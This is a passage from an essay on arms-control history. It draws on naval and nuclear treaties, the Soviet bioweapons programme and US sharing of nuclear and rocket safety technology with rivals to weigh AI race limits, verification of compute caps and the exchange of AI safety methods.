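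Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, much as some Chinese strategists now describe arms control in general. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but the historian David Holloway, who reviews Soviet archives in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that he wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Fear of a lasting American monopoly was therefore one reason the Soviets refused, but better terms might not have changed the outcome.

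The American lead in nuclear weapons didn't last long without a treaty either. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned more accurately in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

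Groves also misjudged what a rival could learn from published information. He supported releasing the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, in August 1945 because he thought it would help the Soviet Union little. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The Smyth Report revealed the scale of the effort and hinted at which methods might work. Officials deciding which AI safety findings are harmless face the same problem, and most of them understand AI far less well than Groves understood the bomb.

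### The naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest historical example of a fixed-ratio rule. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000 tons, or 60 percent as much. The parties scrapped ships to reach these limits. Japan had wanted 70 percent, but American codebreakers read its cables and confirmed press reports that it would accept less, according to an article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Naval History*.

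In return, the parties agreed not to strengthen their fortifications on many Pacific islands, which left an American fleet crossing the ocean without well-equipped forward bases. The United States nominally had five tons of capital ships for every three of Japan's, but its advantage would have been smaller by the time its fleet reached Japanese waters. Retired American officers protested that the clause had crippled the defence of the Philippines. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought that limits could favour Japan because they would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

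Whether the ratio narrowed the gap depends on what would have happened without it. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an online encyclopaedia article and a weak source for such figures, puts Japan at 55 percent of American capital-ship strength before the treaty but only 18 percent of American economic output. In an all-out race, the United States could have pulled far ahead. But Congress was reluctant to complete the fleet it had approved during the First World War, and Japan was building fast. Without a treaty, Japan might have passed 60 percent because the United States did not compete. The treaty therefore kept the gap narrower than American industry could have made it, but may have left it wider than it would have been with the fleet Congress was willing to fund.

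The ratio held for capital ships. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* estimates that by the early 1930s American battleships could fire about 173 percent of the weight of shells that Japan's could. Japan's battleships could therefore fire about 58 percent of the American weight, close to the agreed 60 percent.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, and competition moved to these ships. American admirals wanted large cruisers of 10,000 tons, but Congress authorised eight and at first funded only two. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for these smaller ships. A treaty signed in London in 1930 set them, but by then Japan had closed part of the gap.

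| Measure | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital ships before the 1922 treaty | about 55% |
| Capital-ship tonnage allowed from 1922 | 60% |
| Weight of battleship fire, early 1930s | about 58% |
| Smaller warships allowed in 1930 | 69.75% |
| Heavy cruisers expected in 1935 | 72.2% |
| Heavy cruisers expected in 1938 | just over 60% |
| Japan's demand in 1935 | 100% |

The 1935 figure for heavy cruisers was high because the United States was not due to complete the last of its permitted ships until 1938. A treaty limit allows a navy to build up to a certain size, but each country still has to fund its own ships. Japan gained on the United States without breaking the treaty, by building up to its limit sooner.

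Several Japanese heavy cruisers also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, but a few thousand extra tons mattered less than the number of ships. Japan eventually left the system openly, giving notice in December 1934. It demanded equal limits for the three largest navies and walked out of the next conference in January 1936. When the United States asked in 1938 whether Japan's new battleships kept to the old size limits, Japan refused to give assurances, according to the reference article *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*.

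American and British leaders did little to save the agreement because they expected to win any arms race that followed. President Franklin Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. The ratio lasted while all three governments wanted to save money, and it failed when Japan rejected its lower rank and the other two no longer needed the limits.

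### Nuclear limits that left other routes open

The Limited Test Ban Treaty hardly slowed the nuclear competition. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States carried out about 700 of its roughly 1,030 tests after signing, and the Soviet Union about 490 of its 715. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which benefited everyone, without requiring either side to stop designing new weapons.

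The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground nuclear tests, affected some parts of the balance. The Soviet Union had tested a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, and American critics complained that the United States could no longer gain the same experience, because a bomb that large could not be tested safely underground. But neither side needed bombs of that size to destroy the other. A rule can preserve one side's lead in something that has little effect on the overall contest.

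SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze land-based launchers for long-range nuclear missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, counting those under construction. The United States accepted the smaller number partly because it led in a technology that the agreement did not restrict. Since 1970 it had been fitting single missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target.

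The Soviet Union deployed similar missiles about five years later. By then the launcher limits favoured it, because its missiles were larger. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with up to three warheads each, or 1,650 in total. The Soviet Union was allowed 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, which could carry up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 in total. The United States kept many more of its warheads on submarines, so the Soviet advantage on land did not extend to the whole force. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with multiple warheads.

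The Soviet Union would probably have developed multiple warheads without SALT I, but the agreement's freeze on launchers stopped the United States from responding by building more of them. Limiting one part of military power therefore helped the follower once it had mastered another part that the leader had expected to keep for itself.

The accompanying Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that its creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, a lower risk of war and an advantage for their own side, all at the same time. Officials could therefore support the same treaty for different reasons. Maurer warns against taking negotiations as proof that rivals have become more cooperative.

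The Soviet Union also clearly violated the ABM Treaty by building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled it. A structure that large was easy to find, and even an operating radar would have given the Soviet Union little advantage without a nationwide missile defence.

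### A secret programme under a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. A party that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme,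 defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This case supports the cheating argument more strongly than the others do. A treaty partner ran a huge prohibited programme for about 14 years before a defector exposed it. In Gan's main example of a joint AI pause, a follower that cheats needs only 12 months to overtake the leader. If a hidden AI programme went undetected for as long as the earlier one did, the follower would have far more time than it needed.

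Yet the violation did little to change the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union gained a complete lead, but in weapons that were of limited use against its main rival. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know it exists, and using one openly would have risked nuclear retaliation. Advanced AI would be different because the same system could help with weapons, hacking, industry and further research, so a lead would be useful even if the government kept it secret.

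### When outsiders gain

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which closed a Soviet lead of 1,000. Moscow had good reason to accept the larger cut, because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while Soviet missiles of that range could not reach most of the United States.

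China had not signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, so it could build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. The United States withdrew in 2019. It accused Russia of deploying a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied, and pointed to China's growing arsenal.

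China's benefit from the treaty was probably smaller than that percentage suggests. Missiles of the prohibited range can reach Taiwan, Japan and American bases in the region, so China had strong reasons to build them anyway. The treaty kept the United States from placing similar missiles on land in Asia, but it didn't cover missiles carried by ships and aircraft. China gained only to the extent that the United States would have responded more strongly without the treaty, and for most of those years Washington showed little interest in doing so.

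France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China, which tested one in October 1964, both refused to sign the Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. China exploded a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while the United States had taken more than seven. But the treaty did not help China gain on the superpowers, because they kept improving their weapons through underground tests. By not signing, China avoided a limit that would have been harder on a beginner, since underground tests are more difficult to prepare and measure.

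A country outside a treaty gains most when the parties stop developing the forbidden capability and that capability matters in their rivalry with the outsider. In the earlier AI example, the outsider overtook both parties because they stopped at a common ceiling. If they had only agreed to test their systems more carefully while continuing at nearly full speed, as under the Test Ban, the outsider would have gained much less.

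### Why verification makes arms control rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments sign so few arms control treaties because inspections can expose military weaknesses. Fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity, since a government can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. But an inspection that reveals whether a base holds prohibited weapons may also show how to attack the base.

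Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret build-up costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. Let S be the total value that the agreement creates compared with having none, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward and threaten to take away. Let G be what the cheat gains from success compared with getting caught. Leaving out the discounting of future periods, the agreement can hold if

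(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected punishment, because the rival learns of the build-up either by detecting it or by seeing it succeed. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and success is worth 50, the watching state must detect at least a third of attempts in each period. If success is worth 80, it must detect at least two thirds, so a more decisive weapon requires better monitoring.

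When spies and satellites can't provide enough information to prevent cheating, the arming state has to open its territory. What this reveals must not help the rival so much that attacking or building more weapons becomes better than keeping the agreement. No agreement can work if preventing cheating requires more openness than is safe for the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

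In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections could detect cheating well enough without exposing other secrets, however quickly a cheating state could gain a decisive weapon.

Iraq is an extreme example of the trade-off between verifying disarmament and protecting a state's security. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it was also trying to overthrow him. The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. American intelligence penetrated some of the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

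The naval treaties succeeded because they avoided the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing military weaknesses. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and governments could count them through spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and air forces failed because officials could not tell which factories and aircraft were civilian without inspections, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies it had. The same concern hurt the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied Washington without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

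The INF negotiators found a way to reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it would not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. By 1987 it had settled on access to one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the prohibited type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both sides considered the risk acceptable.

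This case also shows how hard the theory is to test. Soviet political leaders changed their view of inspections partly because they concluded that the military was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. If officials exaggerate the danger of inspections for their own purposes, historians may mistake a bureaucratic excuse for a real security problem. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of global military build-up over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that build-up, because other disputes could also have prevented agreement.

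### The treaties nobody signed

Governments choose which treaties to sign, so signed treaties are a biased sample. A leader won't normally accept a rule that it expects to erase its lead, and a follower won't accept one that it expects to keep it behind permanently. Rivals therefore tend to sign treaties that they expect to leave the balance roughly as it is.

Suppose rivals could sign any of 100 treaties, whose expected effects on the follower's relative strength range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 10. If each side refuses any treaty that it expects to reduce its relative strength by more than 2 points, every signed treaty will have an expected effect between minus 2 and plus 2. A historian who studied only the signed treaties would conclude that arms control barely affects the balance, although many of the rejected ones would have affected it greatly.

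*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the problem that both sides have to want a deal before anyone can design inspections. Each side weighs the shared benefits of cooperation against its wish for the best terms. Failed negotiations, such as those over the Baruch Plan, show part of what is missing, but many possible agreements are never negotiated.

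Selection makes the nuclear negotiations of 1964 and 1972 hard to interpret. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on nuclear missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. SALT I imposed a similar freeze on missiles eight years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which allowed each side to count the other's launchers without inspections. But in 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, while by 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers. Moscow would have had good reason to reject the earlier freeze even with perfect satellites. Because both the satellites and the missile balance changed between the two negotiations, comparing them can't show which mattered more.

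Selection also makes it harder to interpret cases in which the gap narrowed. A leader may become willing to sign a treaty when it sees that its lead will shrink anyway. If the follower then catches up, the treaty appears to have caused a narrowing that would have happened without it.

The cases in which the parties' expectations proved wrong are more informative, because they involved changes that the parties had not chosen. The Soviet Union's larger missiles mattered more once it had multiple warheads, and China's missiles mattered far more in 2017 than in 1987. In both cases the change came from something the treaty did not cover. An AI agreement that lasted long enough could lead to similar surprises, though six cases are too few to estimate how often they would occur or which side they would favour.

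### From missiles to AI

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide, as battleships were. They take a long time to build, need enormous amounts of electricity and are visible to satellites. The software they run is more like biological research, where a hidden project can look like ordinary work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI cannot easily be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A limit on large data centres would therefore be much easier to verify than a limit on what AI systems can do.

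AI's commercial uses make arms control harder. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that inspectors need more access when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that this access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Advanced AI has both problems, much as aircraft did in the 1920s, when the same factory could make airliners or bombers.

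Inspections of AI laboratories would also create a security problem that missile inspections did not. An inspector who learned a missile's design would still need factories and years of work to copy it, whereas someone who copied an AI model's trained parameters could run the model as soon as they had enough chips. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe would then affect the gap directly, because the follower could obtain the leader's best system through verification.

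Something like the INF factory sensor could partly solve this problem. Inspectors could check the number of chips, their power use or the type of work the chips were doing without seeing the model itself. Coe and Vaynman also suggest neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying, but a suspicious government might refuse them because the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help to monitor agreements. Each side would then have to trust that the other had not tampered with the monitoring system.

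Governments would probably find unequal limits harder to accept on AI than on nuclear weapons. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from another hundred missiles, which made it easier for the United States to accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to a country's strategic advantage. If they are right, even a small difference in permitted compute could matter to rival governments.

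Limits on AI would also lose their effect faster than limits on weapons. A power that pauses AI development keeps gaining compute unless the agreement also limits chips, whereas a missile in its silo doesn't change. The Washington treaty kept the same capital-ship ratio for more than a decade, but even a strict compute limit would weaken as training methods improved. By Epoch AI's estimates, a limit set at a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4 would have allowed DeepSeek-V3.2, which is almost as capable, within half a year.

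## Sharing safety technology with rivals: nuclear weapons, rockets and reactors

The United States has had to decide whether to help a rival make a dangerous technology safer. Those decisions are a closer precedent for exchanging AI safety methods than arms control treaties, which mostly restricted what governments could build. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compares four of these decisions, all about nuclear weapons.

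| Rival | Years | Safety technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex devices | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex methods | Shared |

### How a nuclear lock works

The locks are called permissive action links. The simplest kind is a coded switch in the circuit that arms the weapon. Soldiers who have the weapon can't arm it without the code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops had custody of some of them.

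An engineer who hears that description knows most of what matters and can design a lock to suit their own country's weapons. American officials could therefore help the Soviet Union by talking, without entering Soviet weapons plants or handing over parts. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Soviet weapons later had coded locks too, though Soviet engineers might have thought of them without help.

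A simple lock is also easy to beat. Thieves who could try a four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. If the lock shut down after five wrong entries, their chance of guessing the code would fall to 1 in 2,000, but they could still open the casing and bypass the switch with a wire. Designers buried later locks deep inside the warhead, tied them to parts the bomb needs to fire, and added devices that disable the weapon if someone tampers with it.

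To fit such a lock, an engineer has to know how the warhead gets its power, how the firing signal travels and when each part acts. A foreign adviser who sees all this learns a lot about the weapon, and one who explains the American version shows a rival how to defeat American locks. Much of the skill is also tacit, such as a feel for which small changes will make a lock jam in the cold, and is hard to convey in drawings.

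### Trust or motive

Ding uses interviews and archival records to argue that this technical difference decided the four outcomes. Cold War rivals could share basic locks just by explaining the idea. Complex methods required scientists who had worked together long enough to teach a skill without giving away secrets, and only the Americans and Russians had that relationship.

The usual explanation is that a government shares safety technology when it fears an accident more than it fears strengthening its rival, and when it can withstand the political consequences at home. This also fits much of the record. After 1991 Washington had an unusually strong motive to help Russia, a nearly bankrupt state with thousands of warheads. Trust between the scientists grew during the same years, so it is unclear from the Russian case whether motive or trust mattered more. The Soviet case is better evidence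 for Ding's explanation, because the United States shared the idea of locks in the period of the Berlin and Cuban crises, although it gave up very little by sharing it.

Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, gives details of the Chinese case that support both explanations. Hecker directed Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997 and championed cooperation with China, so this is a participant's account. Chinese specialists had asked for help with locks long before the 1990s, during a visit by Hecker's predecessor Harold Agnew to their test site at Lop Nur. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That objection looks weak, since the treaty is meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb and China had had one since 1964. The objection was stronger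 for Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power.

By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists were visiting each other's laboratories and getting on well, and the Chinese were particularly interested in making warheads safer by design. But most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. On Hecker's account, trust between the scientists was growing, and politics stopped it from growing further. Ding's explanation still holds in that the relationship never became close enough for the most sensitive work, but the reason was largely political, as in the rival explanation.

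Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that Washington could use to disable their weapons. A recipient therefore also has to trust the donor, especially if it can't build the device itself.

### Did the recipients gain military strength?

Ding set out to explain when the United States shares safety technology, and did not measure what the recipients gained. A lock doesn't increase a bomb's range or explosive power, but it could still strengthen a nuclear force, because a government that trusts its locks can risk keeping its weapons more ready for use.

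China kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles for decades. This guards against theft and unauthorised launch but slows any response to an attack. With reliable locks on its warheads, a government can leave them on missiles and send them out on trucks and submarines, where an enemy would struggle to destroy them. This increases the government's ability to retaliate without any improvement in the bombs.

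Deploying more weapons can also cancel the gain in safety. Suppose a lock cuts the yearly risk from each deployed weapon by 80 percent, and the government responds by deploying six times as many. The total risk then rises by 20 percent. Stafford and colleagues found the same effect in their model, where a partial safety advance tempted both sides to deploy. The American locks of the 1960s may have had some of this effect, since they made it easier to justify keeping thousands of weapons in Europe. It is much harder to say whether they changed Soviet deployments, because the Soviet Union had strong reasons to disperse its weapons anyway.

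China's last nuclear tests show how closely safety and capability can be connected. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. That week China tested a device at Lop Nur. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles that later enabled China to put several warheads on one missile. The safety improvement came in July 1996, when China tested a device with insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. An American who helped make these designs safer could hardly have avoided helping with their other capabilities.

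### The Long March reviews

The strongest case against sharing comes from the satellite business. In the 1990s, the American companies Hughes Electronics and Loral Space & Communications launched satellites on China's Long March rockets, which were cheap but unreliable. Hughes lost satellites in December 1992 and January 1995, and Loral lost one in February 1996. After each failure, American engineers helped find the cause.

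Hughes blamed the first two failures on the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite during launch. Its engineers thought wind had broken up the fairing, and they also found faults in the Chinese method for calculating how a rocket and its cargo shake each other in flight. The Chinese side disputed parts of this but strengthened the fairing.

The 1996 rocket veered off course within seconds of liftoff and crashed near the launch site. Insurers wanted an independent review before covering another flight, so Loral set up a committee of engineers from several companies. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. The committee doubted this could explain the flight data and suggested looking at other parts. The Chinese engineers later found the fault in one of them. Loral sent a draft of the committee's report to China before the State Department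 had cleared it.

A House committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox began to investigate in June 1998. In the overview of its report, published by CBS News, the committee concluded that both companies had failed to follow American law. It accused Hughes of deliberately going without licences because an application might have been delayed or rejected. According to Hecker, Loral later paid a $14 million fine and Hughes paid $32 million.

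The fines are good evidence that the companies gave help without permission, but not that China's missiles improved, because the law forbids unlicensed help even if the recipient gains nothing from it.

The Long March rockets did become more reliable, flying 75 times in a row without a failure from late 1996 to 2009. If each launch had still had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of such a run would have been less than 1 in 2,000. But China also overhauled its own quality control after the 1996 crash, and its engineers would probably have found the guidance fault eventually. The reviews may have saved them months of searching or prevented the loss of another rocket, but they can't explain thirteen years of successful launches.

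The benefit to missiles is less certain. The Long March rockets descend from a Chinese intercontinental missile, and the Cox Committee was concerned that better rockets would lead to better missiles. Some of the advice was of little use for missiles, since a warhead doesn't need a fairing large enough for a satellite. China's next long-range missiles also used solid fuel and travelled on trucks, unlike the liquid-fuelled Long March. But the method of finding faults could carry over, because engineers who learn to test a theory against flight data can use that skill on any rocket.

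Stanford scholars Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) published a detailed critique of the Cox report, in which Lewis Franklin disputed the allegations about missiles and space technology. Hecker summarises the group's general complaint as being that the report made alarming claims without the context readers needed to judge them. The complaint is fair about missiles. The Cox Committee established that advice had reached China, but nobody has shown how much it improved any missile.

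The case is still a warning, because the reliability that makes a satellite launch safer also makes a missile force stronger. A more reliable rocket loses fewer satellites and endangers fewer people near the launch site. When a missile's reliability rises from 80 to 90 percent, a force of 20 delivers 18 warheads instead of 16, as if its owner had built two or three more missiles. To the extent that the advisers' advice applied to missiles, they could not give China one benefit without the other.

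In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exports. Congress reversed this in October 1998, before the inquiry was over, with a law that returned licensing to the State Department from March 1999 and treated the satellites as munitions. It also required the president to certify that exports of missile-related technology to China would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or space rockets. Congress relaxed the rules for other countries in 2013 but kept them for China.

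The new rules largely ended launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets, but European companies soon offered satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts. China launched one in 2007. American manufacturers therefore lost business, while Chinese rocket engineers kept some foreign customers.

### The laboratory exchange with China

In October 1998 the Cox Committee widened its inquiry to include possible spying at American nuclear laboratories, according to the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's *The Cox Committee Report*. The wider inquiry led to the end of an exchange between three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, which the State Department had approved in 1994.

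Hecker had wanted the exchange to cover basic science and eventually the safety of warheads. Officials from six government bodies oversaw it and limited it to narrower subjects, such as export controls and the protection of nuclear material. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The most important event was a week in June 1998 when scientists in Beijing demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material, so that nobody could remove any unnoticed.

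This kind of knowledge has little to do with designing a bomb. It was also a side issue for the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Hu Side, a former head, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on it. The academy was far more interested in fundamental science, and Hu admitted that cooperation would let China improve its scientific base at lower cost.

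That admission supports the catch-up argument, and so does Hecker's view that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapons than in how American laboratories trained people, chose problems and did research. Better research methods speed up every later project, whereas information about a weapon soon goes out of date. In the terms used earlier for AI, learning these methods increases the follower's speed rather than moving it forward once.

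Most of that learning happened outside the safety exchange. Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, Chinese students filled American graduate schools in the 1990s, and public sources widely described the American method of maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. The academy built a similar modern research system after the exchange had ended, and cancelling the work on nuclear material did little to stop it.

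The Americans also learned from the contact. Agnew brought home rock from Lop Nur, which helped Los Alamos understand how strongly a nuclear test there would shake the ground, and so estimate the size of Chinese explosions from a distance. Later visitors saw more of China's weapons laboratories than any American had before. The United States knew so little about them that it could learn a great deal from even a short visit.

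The exchange ended over leaked warhead secrets, though it was probably not the source of the leak. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about American warheads, including the W88, which American submarines carry. The first workshop took place later, so the joint projects cannot have been the source, though earlier visits might have been. The Cox report accused China of stealing designs for advanced American warheads, and the press linked the theft to Los Alamos. The government prosecuted Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

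A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah was more cautious. It found that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably saved time by concentrating on the most promising designs. It thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads, and it saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons. The panel also warned against giving up scientific contacts. Espionage therefore helped China to some extent, but these findings are weak evidence about whether the exchange also helped.

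After the Cox report, China broke off contact with the American laboratories. Its officials later said they would resume contact only if Washington stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, persuaded his colleagues to accept the first condition but not the second, because officials who saw China's gain as America's loss could not agree that both sides had benefited.

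US work with China's civilian institutes resumed in the 2000s, and much of it was useful. The United States and China secured radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Olympics and later opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes unofficial work by Stanford and Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as nuclear terrorism. More recently, strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to the non-profit organisation NTI (2026). NTI hosted an unofficial meeting at the training centre in July 2026.

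From 1992, China also worked with Russia's weapons laboratories, mainly on science relevant to nuclear weapons, while the Americans kept to security and safeguards. In 1993, for example, a Russian team went to the Chinese academy to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments. American caution could not keep China from learning elsewhere, though it did not cause the Chinese–Russian cooperation, which started first. By 1994, Hecker and several colleagues suspected that Russia had even helped China with the locks that Washington had refused to provide.

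### Reactors that came with an industry

It is hard to transfer a safer reactor without transferring the ability to build one. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse agreed to supply China with four AP1000 reactors and much of the technology behind them. If an AP1000 loses power, gravity and the natural movement of heated water and air keep it cool for three days without pumps or human action. This safety comes from the design of the whole plant, so Chinese companies had to learn to make the large components, assemble them and run the software that predicts how the reactor behaves.

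China learned quickly. The world's first AP1000 started up there in 2018, five years before the first American one entered service. Pan notes in a history of US-China nuclear diplomacy that by 2024 China was building its own version, the CAP1000, next to the original reactors at Haiyang. Hecker writes that China is now building as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined, while the United States has lost much of its construction expertise.

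The transfer explains only part of that reversal. China already had French and Russian reactors to learn from, and its government ordered new plants steadily for years. The American industry had built very little since the 1980s, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after large cost overruns at home. Without the AP1000, China would probably have built more reactors of other types. The deal narrowed the gap in design, but China's steadier orders and greater recent building experience did more to put it ahead in construction.

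Some of the technology may also have reached China illegally. Christopher Ford (2019), then an American assistant secretary of state, recalled in a speech that the United States had indicted Chinese military hackers in 2014 for stealing AP1000 specifications from Westinghouse. Chinese companies were receiving AP1000 technology under contract at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the theft added. The sale made the theft more useful, because engineers who are already building a reactor can make better use of stolen documents about it.

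Ford was more worried about submarines. He said Chinese organisations were using Western civilian software to design reactors for ships, and that this was one reason Washington tightened its rules on nuclear exports to China in October 2018. But he also said the reactors in China's submarines were still decades behind those of NATO countries. More than ten years of civilian transfers had evidently not closed that gap, though software might help with reactors that were still being designed. A submarine needs a small, quiet and very tough reactor, and engineers learn little directly about building one from a power station that fills several buildings.

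Ford and Ding disagree about whether the transfer made Chinese reactors safer. Ford, who was arguing for tighter controls, claimed that Chinese companies had cut corners and that regulators could not keep up with the pace of construction. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that China has a remarkable safety record in nuclear power and often leads the world on safety metrics. A record without disasters would prove little by itself. If a country could expect one serious accident in every 5,000 years of reactor operation, a fleet with 500 such years behind it would have a 90 percent chance of a clean record. Measures of smaller faults are more informative, and on those Ding's assessment is more encouraging than Ford's, though it does not show how much Western designs contributed.

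### What made a transfer affect the gap

The effects varied with how complex the safety method was, how close it was to a dangerous capability and how well the recipient could learn from the contact. The ratings in the table are rough judgements because nobody has measured these cases on a common scale.

| Transfer | Complexity | Closeness to military capability | What the recipient could learn from contact | Likely effect on the gap |
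|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic locks, Soviet Union | Low | Moderate: readier weapons, but no better bombs | Very little | Very small |
| Complex weapons safety, Russia | High | High | Limited, because Russia was already expert | Small |
| Protection of nuclear material, China | Moderate | Low | Some, mainly how American laboratories worked | Small |
| Long March reviews, China | Fairly high | High if the advice applied to missiles | A good deal about finding faults | Some for rockets, unproven for missiles |
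| AP1000 reactors, China | Very high | Low for bombs, higher for naval reactors | A great deal, over years of construction | Considerable for power stations, unproven for submarines |

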